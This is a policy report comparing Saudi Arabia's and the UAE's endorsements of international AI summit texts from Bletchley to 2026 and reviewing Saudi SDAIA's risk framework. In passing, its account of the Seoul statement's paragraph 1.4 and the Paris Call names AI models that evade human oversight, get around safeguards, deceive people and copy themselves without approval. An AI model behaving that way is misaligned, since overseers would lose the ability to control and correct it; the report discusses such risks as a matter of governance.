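# Saudi Arabia, the UAE and the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement on AI

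## From Bletchley to Seoul: what the two states endorsed, November 2023 to May 2024

On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a representative of the European Union adopted a joint statement on artificial intelligence (AI) at the AI Seoul Summit. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) covers the dangers of the most advanced AI models, the use of AI in the economy and the sharing of its benefits. Both Gulf states had endorsed the more general Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Neither joined the Seoul Declaration, which a smaller group of leaders agreed the day before the ministers met.

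The Seoul meeting was the second in a series of international AI summits. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Paris followed in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published by Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications. The UAE, previously a guest, will co-chair the Geneva meeting and host the 2028 summit, according to a report from its state news agency carried by Sharjah 24, *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026).

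None of the texts from these summits is a treaty. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) called the Bletchley agreement "non-binding", and the Seoul Ministerial Statement has no ratification clause, no duty to report and no body to check compliance. Here, "endorse" means only that a government let its name stand in the list of those who agree, though newspapers, and sometimes the hosts, write that countries "signed". With no court or inspector, the wording is the only standard available, so small differences in it matter more than they would in a press release.

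Two terms in the Seoul Ministerial Statement need explaining. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. That standard changes over time, so a model at the frontier in 2023 may be ordinary three years later, and a country can gain or lose a frontier developer even if no one there changes what they are doing. An "AI safety institute" is a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the time of the Bletchley summit. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced institutes too by the time of the Seoul meeting, and that the European Union intended its AI Office to do the same job. Its count includes neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE.

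Abdullah Alghamdi spoke for Saudi Arabia in this period, and Omar Al Olama for the UAE. Alghamdi is president of the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), the government's lead agency for AI. Al Olama has been the UAE's minister of state for AI since 2017, and the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama* describes him as the world's first minister for AI.

### The Bletchley Declaration

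Arab News' *Saudi Arabia is one of 28 countries to sign Bletchley Declaration* (2023) records that Alghamdi attended the Bletchley Park summit, and Duncan's *Bletchley Declaration targets 'harms' in a new age of AI* records that Al Olama did. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), published on the summit's first day, 1 November 2023, lists Saudi Arabia and the UAE among the countries endorsing the declaration.

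Much of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is about risk. The countries agreed that frontier AI could do substantial damage through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control", where a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. They were worried because nobody fully understands what these models can do, and so nobody can predict it well. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier systems may amplify disinformation. In the best-known sentence, they said that the most significant capabilities have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

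That is a strong claim for 28 governments to endorse, but their commitments in response were weaker. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to make their own risk-based policies, though approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The text presents safety testing mainly as a task for developers, because they bear a "particularly strong responsibility". The only date it mentions is 2024, when the governments hoped to meet again.

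A smaller group went further on the second day. Leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union met AI companies to discuss testing. According to the chair's summary, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), these governments recognised an increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models developed within their countries. An external evaluation is a test of a model by someone other than its developer, and the group wanted these tests both before and after release. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were not in this group. Its membership and wording both reappeared in Seoul.

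### Two sessions in Seoul

The two-day Seoul summit opened on 21 May with an online leaders' meeting chaired by South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Ministers met in person on 22 May.

The leaders' text is the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), which came with an annex on cooperation in AI safety science. The same ten countries and the European Union agreed to both. In the declaration they backed one another's efforts to create or expand safety institutes. In the annex they set out an ambition to build "an international network among key partners", whose members might share information about particular models, monitor harms and safety incidents, and build evaluations jointly. These activities are optional ("may include"), but they are more concrete than what the ministers adopted a day later, which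 doesn't mention exchanging information about specific models or monitoring incidents.

No official statement from the time explains why the two Gulf states were missing, but the reported guest list suggests that the hosts did not invite them. South Korea's presidential office named the leaders of the Group of Seven countries, Australia and Singapore as invitees, according to the Associated Press report in Michigan Public's *World leaders seek unity on AI at virtual summit* (2024). Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office* lists the same countries. Asked why China was not invited, a Korean official replied that the hosts had discussed invitations mainly among those who attended the Bletchley summit. China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE had all attended Bletchley, so the official may have meant only the second-day group on testing, which matches the Seoul leaders' list exactly.

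The leaders' text also calls for protecting "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights", while the ministers' text mentions neither democratic values nor the rule of law. This wording did not decide who attended the leaders' session, because the group had already met six months earlier. A state could also join the outcome document without attending, as Australia did, according to *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

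The ministers' session had wider participation. The UK government's programme for the *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) describes it as a meeting of the 30 countries, plus the European Union and the United Nations, that were taking part in the International AI Safety Report. The report is an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, and its interim edition had just come out. Fewer attended. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists 19 governments, including both Gulf states, plus the European Commission and the United Nations. That makes 21 delegations, the figure in Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*.

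If the Japanese list is complete, nine of the 27 countries that adopted the statement had no representative at the meeting: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were both represented.

Alghamdi represented Saudi Arabia, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins global leaders at Seoul summit to advance AI safety* (2024). South Korea's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, and Transport (2024), which hosted him that week for talks on smart cities, also noted that he had come to the country for the ministers' session. The UK government's participants list for the *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) gives only governments and organisations, and the Korean and Japanese accounts do not name the UAE's delegate either. Al Olama is the obvious candidate, but that is a guess. The UK list does include two Abu Dhabi organisations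 that develop AI, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Companies had a separate text in Seoul, the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 firms accepted on the first day.

Alghamdi's speech to the ministers, as Bawaba AI reported it, went further than the statement he was there to adopt. He promised that the kingdom would contribute to international safety standards and draw on the International AI Safety Report when making policy. He also called for prioritizing safety assessments and "stringent protocols", and said Saudi Arabia was already leading in setting international standards. At a separate roundtable he praised open-source AI and asked for strong regulatory frameworks to go with it, according to Arab News' *SDAIA chief calls for strong legal frameworks to mitigate AI risks* (2024). These remarks show what the government wanted others to hear, but they did not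 add to what it endorsed.

The list of endorsers changed a little between the two summits. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Mexico and New Zealand first appear on the Seoul list, and New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration later, in October 2024. China's absence is odd because its delegates attended the Seoul summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* confirms that China took part in the day's discussions on safety, but gives no reason why it stayed off the list. Saudi Arabia and the UAE endorsed both texts, including the Seoul statement that China, one of the world's main AI powers, had helped to discuss but did not adopt.

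### What the ministers agreed, paragraph by paragraph

In the preamble, the ministers said they wanted to move on to "actionable items", and in the next sentence they acknowledged "our different domestic capacities". They did not define capacity, so a poor state with few engineers can cite the phrase as an excuse for doing less, and in principle so can a rich state that has assigned its engineers to other work.

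Paragraph 1.1 lists general principles such as transparency and human oversight, and encourages "all relevant actors" to follow them. The substance starts in paragraph 1.2, which combines three separate ideas.

In the first sentence of 1.2, the endorsing states say "We recognize our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier AI. They accept the task without promising to do it by any date or in any particular way. The "frameworks" could be statutes, regulators' guidelines or voluntary codes. The sentence covers only models that are "commercially or publicly available", which excludes systems that an army or a company keeps to itself. It also covers deployment and use as well as development, so a country where people only use foreign frontier models still has a role.

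The commitment on external evaluation is narrower. The ministers recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" for frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", where those models could pose severe risks. A country that imports all its frontier models has no obligation under this sentence. The wording is also circular, because it limits external evaluations to models that could pose severe risks, and testing is one of the main ways to identify those models.

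It is worth setting this beside the words of the ten countries and the European Union at Bletchley:

| | Safety testing session, November 2023 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, paragraph 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The government's role | Seeing that external evaluations take place | Promoting credible external evaluations |
| Which models | Frontier models developed in the country | The same, if they could pose severe risks |
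| When | Before and after deployment | No timing given |

Saudi Arabia and the UAE have endorsed the right-hand column only. It would be unfair to hold either of them to the left.

The third idea in 1.2 is the severe-risk threshold, which is the level at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. The ministers acknowledged a role in identifying such thresholds together with companies, academics, civil society and other countries. They set no numbers, but named factors that might count in judging a model, including its capabilities, its safeguards, how well those safeguards hold up against attack, and how many people it reaches.

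Paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4, the most specific part of the document, partly explain what "severe" means. In 1.3 the ministers recognised a severe risk in any model that could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. They tied this to existing law, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, "in accordance with each state's obligations", so the paragraph adds no new legal duty.

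Paragraph 1.4 concerns models that evade human oversight. Governments had spoken of "issues of control" at Bletchley, and in Seoul they named specific behaviours: getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, and copying or adapting themselves without human approval. They considered a model's "propensity", or what it tends to do, as well as its capability, or what it could do if pushed. This was unusually direct language for governments in 2024, and both Gulf states endorsed it. The wording on how to respond is weaker, though. The ministers "note the importance" of gathering more data on highly autonomous models and "acknowledge the necessity" of preventing misuse or misalignment, where a model pursues ends its makers did not intend. Paragraph 1.5 then puts particular responsibility on developers.

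Under paragraph 1.6, the ministers "plan to" use "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions" to share best practices and evaluation datasets, "as appropriate", and to work together on guidelines for safety testing. The words "or other relevant institutions" leave room for states without a safety institute to take part. The ministers did not define "relevant", so an existing data authority, standards office or university laboratory might qualify. They also asked for testing methods that take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, which gives Arabic-speaking countries an obvious place to contribute.

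The innovation and inclusivity parts focus more on benefits. The ministers supported AI in public services and industry, easier access to AI resources for small firms and researchers, low-power chips, AI education, and a larger role for developing countries. They also recognised that governments should consider legal frameworks for personal data and intellectual property (2.1). The phrase "we are committed" occurs four times in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in paragraphs 2.3, 3.2 and 3.3, always about access to AI, education about AI or the advancement of AI. It never occurs in the safety part, where "plan to" in 1.6 is among the firmest wording.

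The hosts' publicity went further than the statement. The UK government announced that 27 nations "commit to work together on severe AI risks" and that they had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* used "red lines" in its headline, though its reporter also found that the statement "lacked specificity". That criticism is right about the duties but less fair to paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4. The Saudi Gazette report instead covered cooperation on testing, small businesses and climate change. It mentioned managing significant risks in general terms but left out the thresholds, the weapons and the evasion of oversight.

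The ministers return to the thresholds in paragraph W3, in the closing part of the statement. They "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds and define the capabilities that could pose severe risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France, which was less than nine months away. They named no lead country or drafting group, and did not settle whether the proposals should come from all of them jointly or from whoever chose to write one.

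### The four Seoul undertakings

Four things in the safety part are definite enough to check against what a government later does. This report calls all four "undertakings" for convenience, though the word is stronger than the verbs used in some of them.

| Undertaking | Paragraph | The ministers' verb | What a state could point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks for managing frontier AI risk | 1.2 | "recognize our role" | A law, regulation or official guideline that deals with frontier models as such |
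| External evaluation of home-built frontier models | 1.2 | "recognize our increasing role in promoting" | Outside tests of a national developer's model, with some government push behind them |
| Cooperation through a safety institute or similar body | 1.6 | "plan to" | A named body that shares test methods or data with its counterparts abroad |
| Joint work on severe-risk thresholds | 1.2, W3 | "acknowledge our role"; "plan to collaborate" | A proposal, or a recorded part in drafting one |

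These commitments do not apply equally to the two states. The duty to have a risk framework covers every country where people use commercial frontier models, so it applies to both Saudi Arabia and the UAE. A general code of AI ethics would be a weak response because the duty concerns frontier models, though the wording does not rule out such a code as a start. The need for external evaluation depends on whether anyone in the country builds a model near the frontier that could pose severe risks, which may vary by country and year. If nobody does, a state with no record of evaluations has not breached the commitment.

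Cooperation through an institution is the easiest of the four to meet. A state could meet it with a body it already had in May 2024, provided that body takes part in some exchange.

Joint work on thresholds is the undertaking for which it is hardest to hold any single government responsible, since 27 countries and the European Union planned it together and any one of them could wait for the others. It is also the only undertaking with a date, the Paris summit of February 2025.

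## Paris, New Delhi and after: which later declarations each state joined, 2025 and 2026

The ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for severe-risk thresholds ready before the next summit, the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. That summit's outcome text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) (the Paris Statement), contains no thresholds and does not use the words "frontier", "threshold" or "severe".

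### The Paris Statement

Most of the Paris Statement is about spreading AI and its benefits. The signatories affirmed six priorities, including narrower digital divides, innovation without market concentration, and AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet". They also pointed to a new platform for public-interest AI and planned observatories on AI's effects on energy and jobs. Nine countries founded the platform, but Saudi Arabia and the UAE were not among them. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI.

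The text covers safety in one paragraph of three sentences, where the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and took note of "the voluntary commitments launched there". They also said they would keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity" and continue working on transparency. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the text. In the Seoul statement nine months earlier, ministers had written about chemical and biological weapons and about models that copy themselves without permission.

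The Paris Statement didn't cancel anything agreed in Seoul and gave governments almost nothing new to do about frontier AI, so a state that stayed out gave up very little on frontier AI. It had no more legal weight than the earlier texts. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), which records EU member states' vote to approve the text, classes it as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument.

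### Saudi Arabia's absence

Saudi Arabia sent a more senior delegation to Paris than it had sent to Seoul. The Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *On behalf of His Royal Highness the Crown Prince* (2025) records that the foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, led it, accompanied by Alghamdi of SDAIA and the Saudi ambassador to France. But the kingdom is missing from the French list of signatories, the Canadian government's copy and a version on the Icelandic government's site.

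The ministry's notice doesn't mention the Paris Statement, so it gives no reason why the kingdom didn't sign. A British government spokesperson complained that the text had too little on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The United States did not immediately explain its decision not to sign, as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. Riyadh may not have shared the British objection, or objected at all. Participants from more than 100 countries came to Paris and only about 60 countries endorsed the text, so many others didn't sign either.

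### The conflicting lists and the UAE

The UAE's case is more complicated because the published lists differ. The French president's press office published a list on 11 February with 58 numbered countries, including the UAE at number 55, but Estonia appears twice, so the real total is 57. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a copy that lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, for a total of 58. That copy also includes the UAE.

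The Icelandic version lists 61 countries, leaving out the UAE, South Africa and the Vatican and adding six others. Climate Action also counted 61 countries, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. HCAMag counted 64 signatories and named the Vatican among them, which suggests that yet another version was circulating.

Late signatures would explain the six extra names, but not the three missing ones. The Élysée, the French president's office, said that more countries might sign in the hours after the event, according to Pineau and colleagues.

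The UAE endorsed the Paris Statement, according to the host's own list, which is the best evidence available. Its absence from one government's website is weak evidence that it withdrew. The three missing signatories have no obvious grievance in common, and France had already issued its list with one country entered twice, so a clerical error is at least as plausible as a change of mind in Abu Dhabi.

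### The New Delhi Declaration

Both states endorsed the outcome text of the next summit, the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026. The copy from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. This list also grew after the event. On 21 February the Emirati state news agency counted 88 endorsers in a report that Aletihad published as *AI Impact Summit 2026 adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The crown prince of Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, led the UAE's delegation, which The National (2026) called strong.

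The New Delhi list includes the United States and Britain, which had both stayed out of the Paris Statement, as well as China, Russia and Iran. The declaration requires little of them, and a text that all these governments can accept is unlikely to require much. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a fairly short document. The usual verbs are "recognize" and "take note of", applied mostly to platforms, playbooks and guiding principles that a country may use or ignore.

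In the first of the two paragraphs headed "Secure and Trusted AI", the endorsing states recognised the importance of security in AI systems, of "industry-led voluntary measures", of technical solutions, and of policy frameworks that allow innovation while serving the public interest. In the second, they recognised the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone can adapt, accompanied by a voluntary guidance note.

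Beside the Seoul text, the gaps are large:

| | Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | A category of its own, with its own duties | Not mentioned |
| Dangers named | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | None; the words "risk" and "safety" do not occur |
| Testing | Governments promote external evaluation of home-built models | Benchmarks and tools available through the Trusted AI Commons |
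| Thresholds | Proposals planned before the Paris summit | Not mentioned |
| Who acts | Governments, with particular responsibility on developers | Industry through voluntary measures, alongside "appropriate policy frameworks" |

The two texts overlap on shared testing resources. In Seoul, the ministers planned to exchange best practices and evaluation datasets, and a country could put these in the Trusted AI Commons. For example, if a Saudi or Emirati body contributed an Arabic-language safety benchmark, that would count as progress under both texts.

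Saudi Arabia's and the UAE's endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration is poor evidence that either state still holds to what it said in Seoul, because a government could endorse every line of the declaration while believing that frontier models pose no special danger.

### The Paris Call and the missing thresholds

A smaller group returned to frontier risk on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which is separate from the Paris Statement of 2025 and much more pointed.

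The signatories, which include companies as well as governments, committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They singled out cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over a model. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to accept independent third-party evaluation overseen by national authorities. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training.

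This is the nearest thing to a sequel to the safety part of the Seoul text, and neither Gulf state was among its first signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had nine, with Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain added. (A Japanese company, Sakana AI, dropped off between the two lists without explanation, which is another reason not to build much on the missing names of 2025.)

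Bahrain's signature shows that a Gulf monarchy could join. But only five of the 27 countries that had adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement were on the list of 10 November: Britain, Canada, France, Japan and the Netherlands. The text also remains open to new endorsements, so the absence of Saudi Arabia and the UAE in its first two days is weak evidence that they were reluctant to join.

The Paris Call doesn't contain the thresholds either. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, pointed out that it sets no shared risk limits, and reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks teeth. So 21 months after the Seoul ministers' own deadline, a willing group of governments and leading developers had only agreed to build a common framework. The Paris Statement and the New Delhi Declaration contain nothing on thresholds. The whole Seoul group shares responsibility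 for this failure, not Saudi Arabia or the UAE in particular.

### The testing network and the expert report

The international network that leaders planned in the annex to the Seoul Declaration is the obvious place to carry out the third Seoul undertaking, cooperation through a safety institute or similar body. The Paris Call gives the network's current name as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes neither "safety" nor "institute". The Call's signatories recognised that the network could help make evaluation methods and results easier to compare, and easier for countries in different regions to use.

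Membership in this network would be about the clearest evidence that a state had acted on the third undertaking. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE helped to plan the network in Seoul, but either may have joined since, because a network of this kind can admit members at any time.

Both states also attended the Seoul ministers' session for countries taking part in the International AI Safety Report. Taking part may mean naming an expert to advise the writers or just following the work, and attendance does not show which applied to either state. Even naming an expert would be modest evidence of cooperation on testing, since the report reviews existing research and does not test models.

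### Protecting children

The day after the Paris Call, the UAE joined a separate French-backed declaration on AI safety for children. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reported the decision from the Paris Peace Forum, an annual meeting on international cooperation, where participants heard that children must never be exposed to untested AI models. Noura Al Kaabi, a UAE minister of state, cited her country's "Year of the Family" campaign as an example of its work at a ministerial round-table there, according to The National's *Noura Al Kaabi champions children's rights at Paris Peace Forum* (2026).

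The text is probably the charter of commitments on making AI safer for children that the French presidency published that evening (Élysée, *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus*, 2026). It came from the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence, which France, Spain and UNICEF launched in Geneva on 7 July 2026 (UNICEF, *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Seventeen countries had signed the coalition's founding declaration when UN News (2026) listed them, and neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE was among them.

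The UAE therefore seems to have joined between July and November. Saudi Arabia's position on the November text is not established. Its absence from the July list does not settle the question, since the UAE seems to have joined after that list.

The charter of commitments is a political promise, and its concern is much narrower than Seoul's. A rule that companies must test a chatbot before children use it would be a real safeguard and would bring some outside pressure for testing. But it would not establish whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, the sort of risk the Seoul ministers had in mind when they wrote about external evaluation.

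### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The UAE has also joined a series of texts on the AI supply chain under Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure chips, minerals, energy and data centres among trusted partners. Middle East Online's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* described the initiative's original declaration as non-binding. The UAE joined in January 2026. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs the initiative, said that month that talks on Saudi membership were in the "early stages", according to The National (2026).

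At a second summit in Washington in June, 35 countries signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, according to the UAE Embassy (2026). They recommitted to pro-innovation policy, private research and resilient supply chains. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) does not name Saudi Arabia among the Gulf signatories.

The UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November 2026, but Saudi Arabia did not. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain.

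They agreed to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology includes software, materials and manufacturing know-how whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile power a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems. They also called for stronger enforcement of each country's own rules on access to these assets, and planned five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

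The US State Department described the result as "a working partnership with a common baseline". In practice, the text encourages signatories to tighten their national controls and coordinate more with each other, and leaves enforcement to each government. This matters to the UAE mainly because it imports American chips.

The San Francisco Declaration is only weakly linked to the Seoul undertakings, although the word "safeguarding" in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) could suggest a closer link. The San Francisco signatories were worried about who gets hold of the technology, while the Seoul ministers were worried about what a model might do, including in the hands of its rightful owner. Keeping a powerful model away from thieves does reduce misuse, but a government could do everything it agreed to in San Francisco without testing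 a model or setting a threshold.

Since Seoul, the UAE has signed more texts than Saudi Arabia, but the extra ones are about trade, technology security and children. In later summit declarations, neither state has gone beyond what it endorsed on frontier risk in May 2024.

| Text | Saudi Arabia | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | Not among the endorsers | Not among the endorsers |
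| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | Not on the French, Canadian or Icelandic list | On the French and Canadian lists, not on the Icelandic one |
| Pax Silica declaration | Talks in "early stages" in January 2026 | Joined in January 2026 |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, June 2026 | Not among the Gulf signatories named in the press | Signed |
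| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Not on the list of 10 November | Not on the list of 10 November |
| Child-protection declaration, 10 November 2026 | Not established | Joined |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November 2026 | Did not sign | Signed |

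## Saudi Arabia's AI authorities and rules since Seoul, 2024 to 2026

Saudi Arabia has endorsed only one of the later summit declarations, the one from New Delhi, which does not mention frontier AI. Evidence that it has acted on the Seoul Ministerial Statement therefore has to come mostly from its own institutions and rules. In 2026 SDAIA, the government's lead agency for AI, produced a risk management framework, which is guidance, and a Responsible AI Policy, which was still a draft in September. The policy would bind companies and let SDAIA block the release of an AI system.

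### SDAIA as promoter and supervisor

SDAIA's authority over AI comes from Cabinet Resolution 292 of December 2019. The resolution makes it responsible for writing policies, standards and controls for data and AI and monitoring compliance with them, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker*. This mandate is broad, but SDAIA has little power to enforce what it writes about AI. The law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes SDAIA's AI guidelines as non-binding unless another law gives them force. In practice, SDAIA enforces mainly through the Personal Data Protection Law, which governs how organisations collect, process and transfer personal data. That law applies to a company that trains a model on Saudi patients' medical records, but it may not apply to one whose model can explain how to make a nerve agent if no personal data is involved.

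Other regulators cover parts of AI. The National Cybersecurity Authority took comments until 5 August 2026 on draft guidelines for applying cybersecurity requirements to AI systems (NCA's *AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* (2026)). In July 2026, the communications regulator issued a guide to AI adoption for technology companies (CST's *الدليل التوعوي لتبني الذكاء الاصطناعي لدى الشركات التقنية* (2026)). CST's summary describes the guide as non-binding.

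SDAIA also promotes AI. It leads the national AI strategy, and in June 2026 it published a draft "AI First" policy to increase the use of AI in public bodies, according to Akhbaar 24's *توجيه الجهات الحكومية باعتماد سياسة الذكاء الاصطناعي أولاً*. SDAIA would therefore have to encourage ministries to adopt AI and also tell them when a system is too dangerous to use. Officials whose superiors want adoption figures to rise have a reason to judge a promising product leniently.

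Britain has a similar arrangement, having set up its AI safety institute inside the ministry that also promotes the country's AI industry. The Seoul statement doesn't require a supervisor to be independent of government, but it calls for "credible" external evaluations, and SDAIA's double role makes credibility harder to earn. The conflict of interest is greatest when SDAIA develops AI itself, as it did with ALLaM, its Arabic language model.

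### How the risk management framework works

SDAIA launched the National Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework on 14 July 2026 as guidance for government and private organisations, according to Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026). *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, is the most detailed English account and dates the document to April. SDAIA wrote the framework for developers, for the operators who run AI systems day to day, and for policymakers who must judge whether existing rules are adequate.

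Gowling WLG lists five phases in the process, while Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Introduces National Framework for Managing AI Risks* lists four because it combines identifying and assessing risks into one step.

An organisation starts by describing its system's purpose, prohibited uses, input and output data, and the points where a person must check the result. It also decides which changes to the system will trigger a new assessment.

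Next it lists the risks under seven headings, from bias and privacy to job losses and unreliable behaviour. For each risk it records whether the source is the system or a person, whether the harm would be intentional, and whether it would appear before or after launch. Some of these risks also worried the ministers in Seoul. The heading for harmful use covers deliberate misuse for fraud, spying and cyberattacks, and the one for human-machine interaction covers loss of human control and over-reliance on the system. Gowling WLG's examples do not include chemical and biological weapons, which the ministers singled out.

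The third phase is a calculation. The organisation rates each risk from 1 to 4 for likelihood and from 1 to 4 for impact, and multiplies the two. These are all the possible results:

| Likelihood in a year | Low impact (1) | Medium impact (2) | High impact (3) | Catastrophic impact (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, under 1% (1) | 1, Low | 2, Low | 3, Medium | 4, Medium |
| Unlikely, 1–10% (2) | 2, Low | 4, Medium | 6, Medium | 8, High |
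| Likely, 10–50% (3) | 3, Medium | 6, Medium | 9, High | 12, High |
| Near-certain, 50% or more (4) | 4, Medium | 8, High | 12, High | 16, Catastrophic |

In the fourth phase the organisation chooses what to do about each risk. It can avoid the risk by redesigning or stopping the system, mitigate it with safeguards, transfer part of it through contracts or insurance, or accept it if it falls within agreed limits. Every safeguard gets an owner, a timeline and a measure of success. The organisation then scores the remaining risk and formally decides whether to approve the system, launch it with conditions, limit it or stop it. The last phase is monitoring, which includes watching for errors and for changes in the data, updating the list of risks, and investigating incidents.

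SDAIA's worked example describes a government agency that uses a large language model to help staff draft memos and internal reports. A person reviews everything the model writes, and staff may not give it sensitive information. SDAIA lists eight risks in the example and rates all of them Medium.

For example, suppose the model puts a false figure into a memo. The scores here are illustrative, not SDAIA's. If the agency rates the likelihood as Likely and the impact as Medium, the score is 3 × 2 = 6, which is Medium. It might then have a named official check every figure against its source. If that reduces the likelihood to Unlikely, the score falls to 2 × 2 = 4, which is still Medium. The agency could launch the tool on condition that the checks continue, and reassess it if staff start using it for public documents.

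This arithmetic is sensible for an office tool but works badly for the dangers discussed in Seoul. A model with a 0.5% chance each year of helping someone to kill thousands of people is rated Rare and Catastrophic, so it scores 4. That is the same score as the false figure after the official's checks, or a trivial nuisance that is almost certain to happen. A catastrophe reaches the top band only if it has at least a 50% chance of happening within a year, which is far too late to give the highest warning.

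Developers do not have to follow the score, and a careful one could decide to stop based on the impact rating alone. But a busy manager who handles risks in order of score would reach the rare catastrophe late. SDAIA's definition of risk also includes uncertainty about how a model will behave, but the multiplication has no separate factor for it.

The framework isn't binding. Akhbaar 24's *سدايا تطلق الإطار الوطني لإدارة مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي* calls it a guidance reference, which fits CMS's general description of SDAIA's documents. *Saudi Arabia ICT*, an undated notice from the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, reported that an earlier draft outlined "compliance requirements" for developers and deployers. Either SDAIA softened the text or the department mistook advice for obligations. Gowling WLG still expects the framework to influence future enforcement and liability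 decisions, which is plausible because a court or regulator could use it as a standard of reasonable care.

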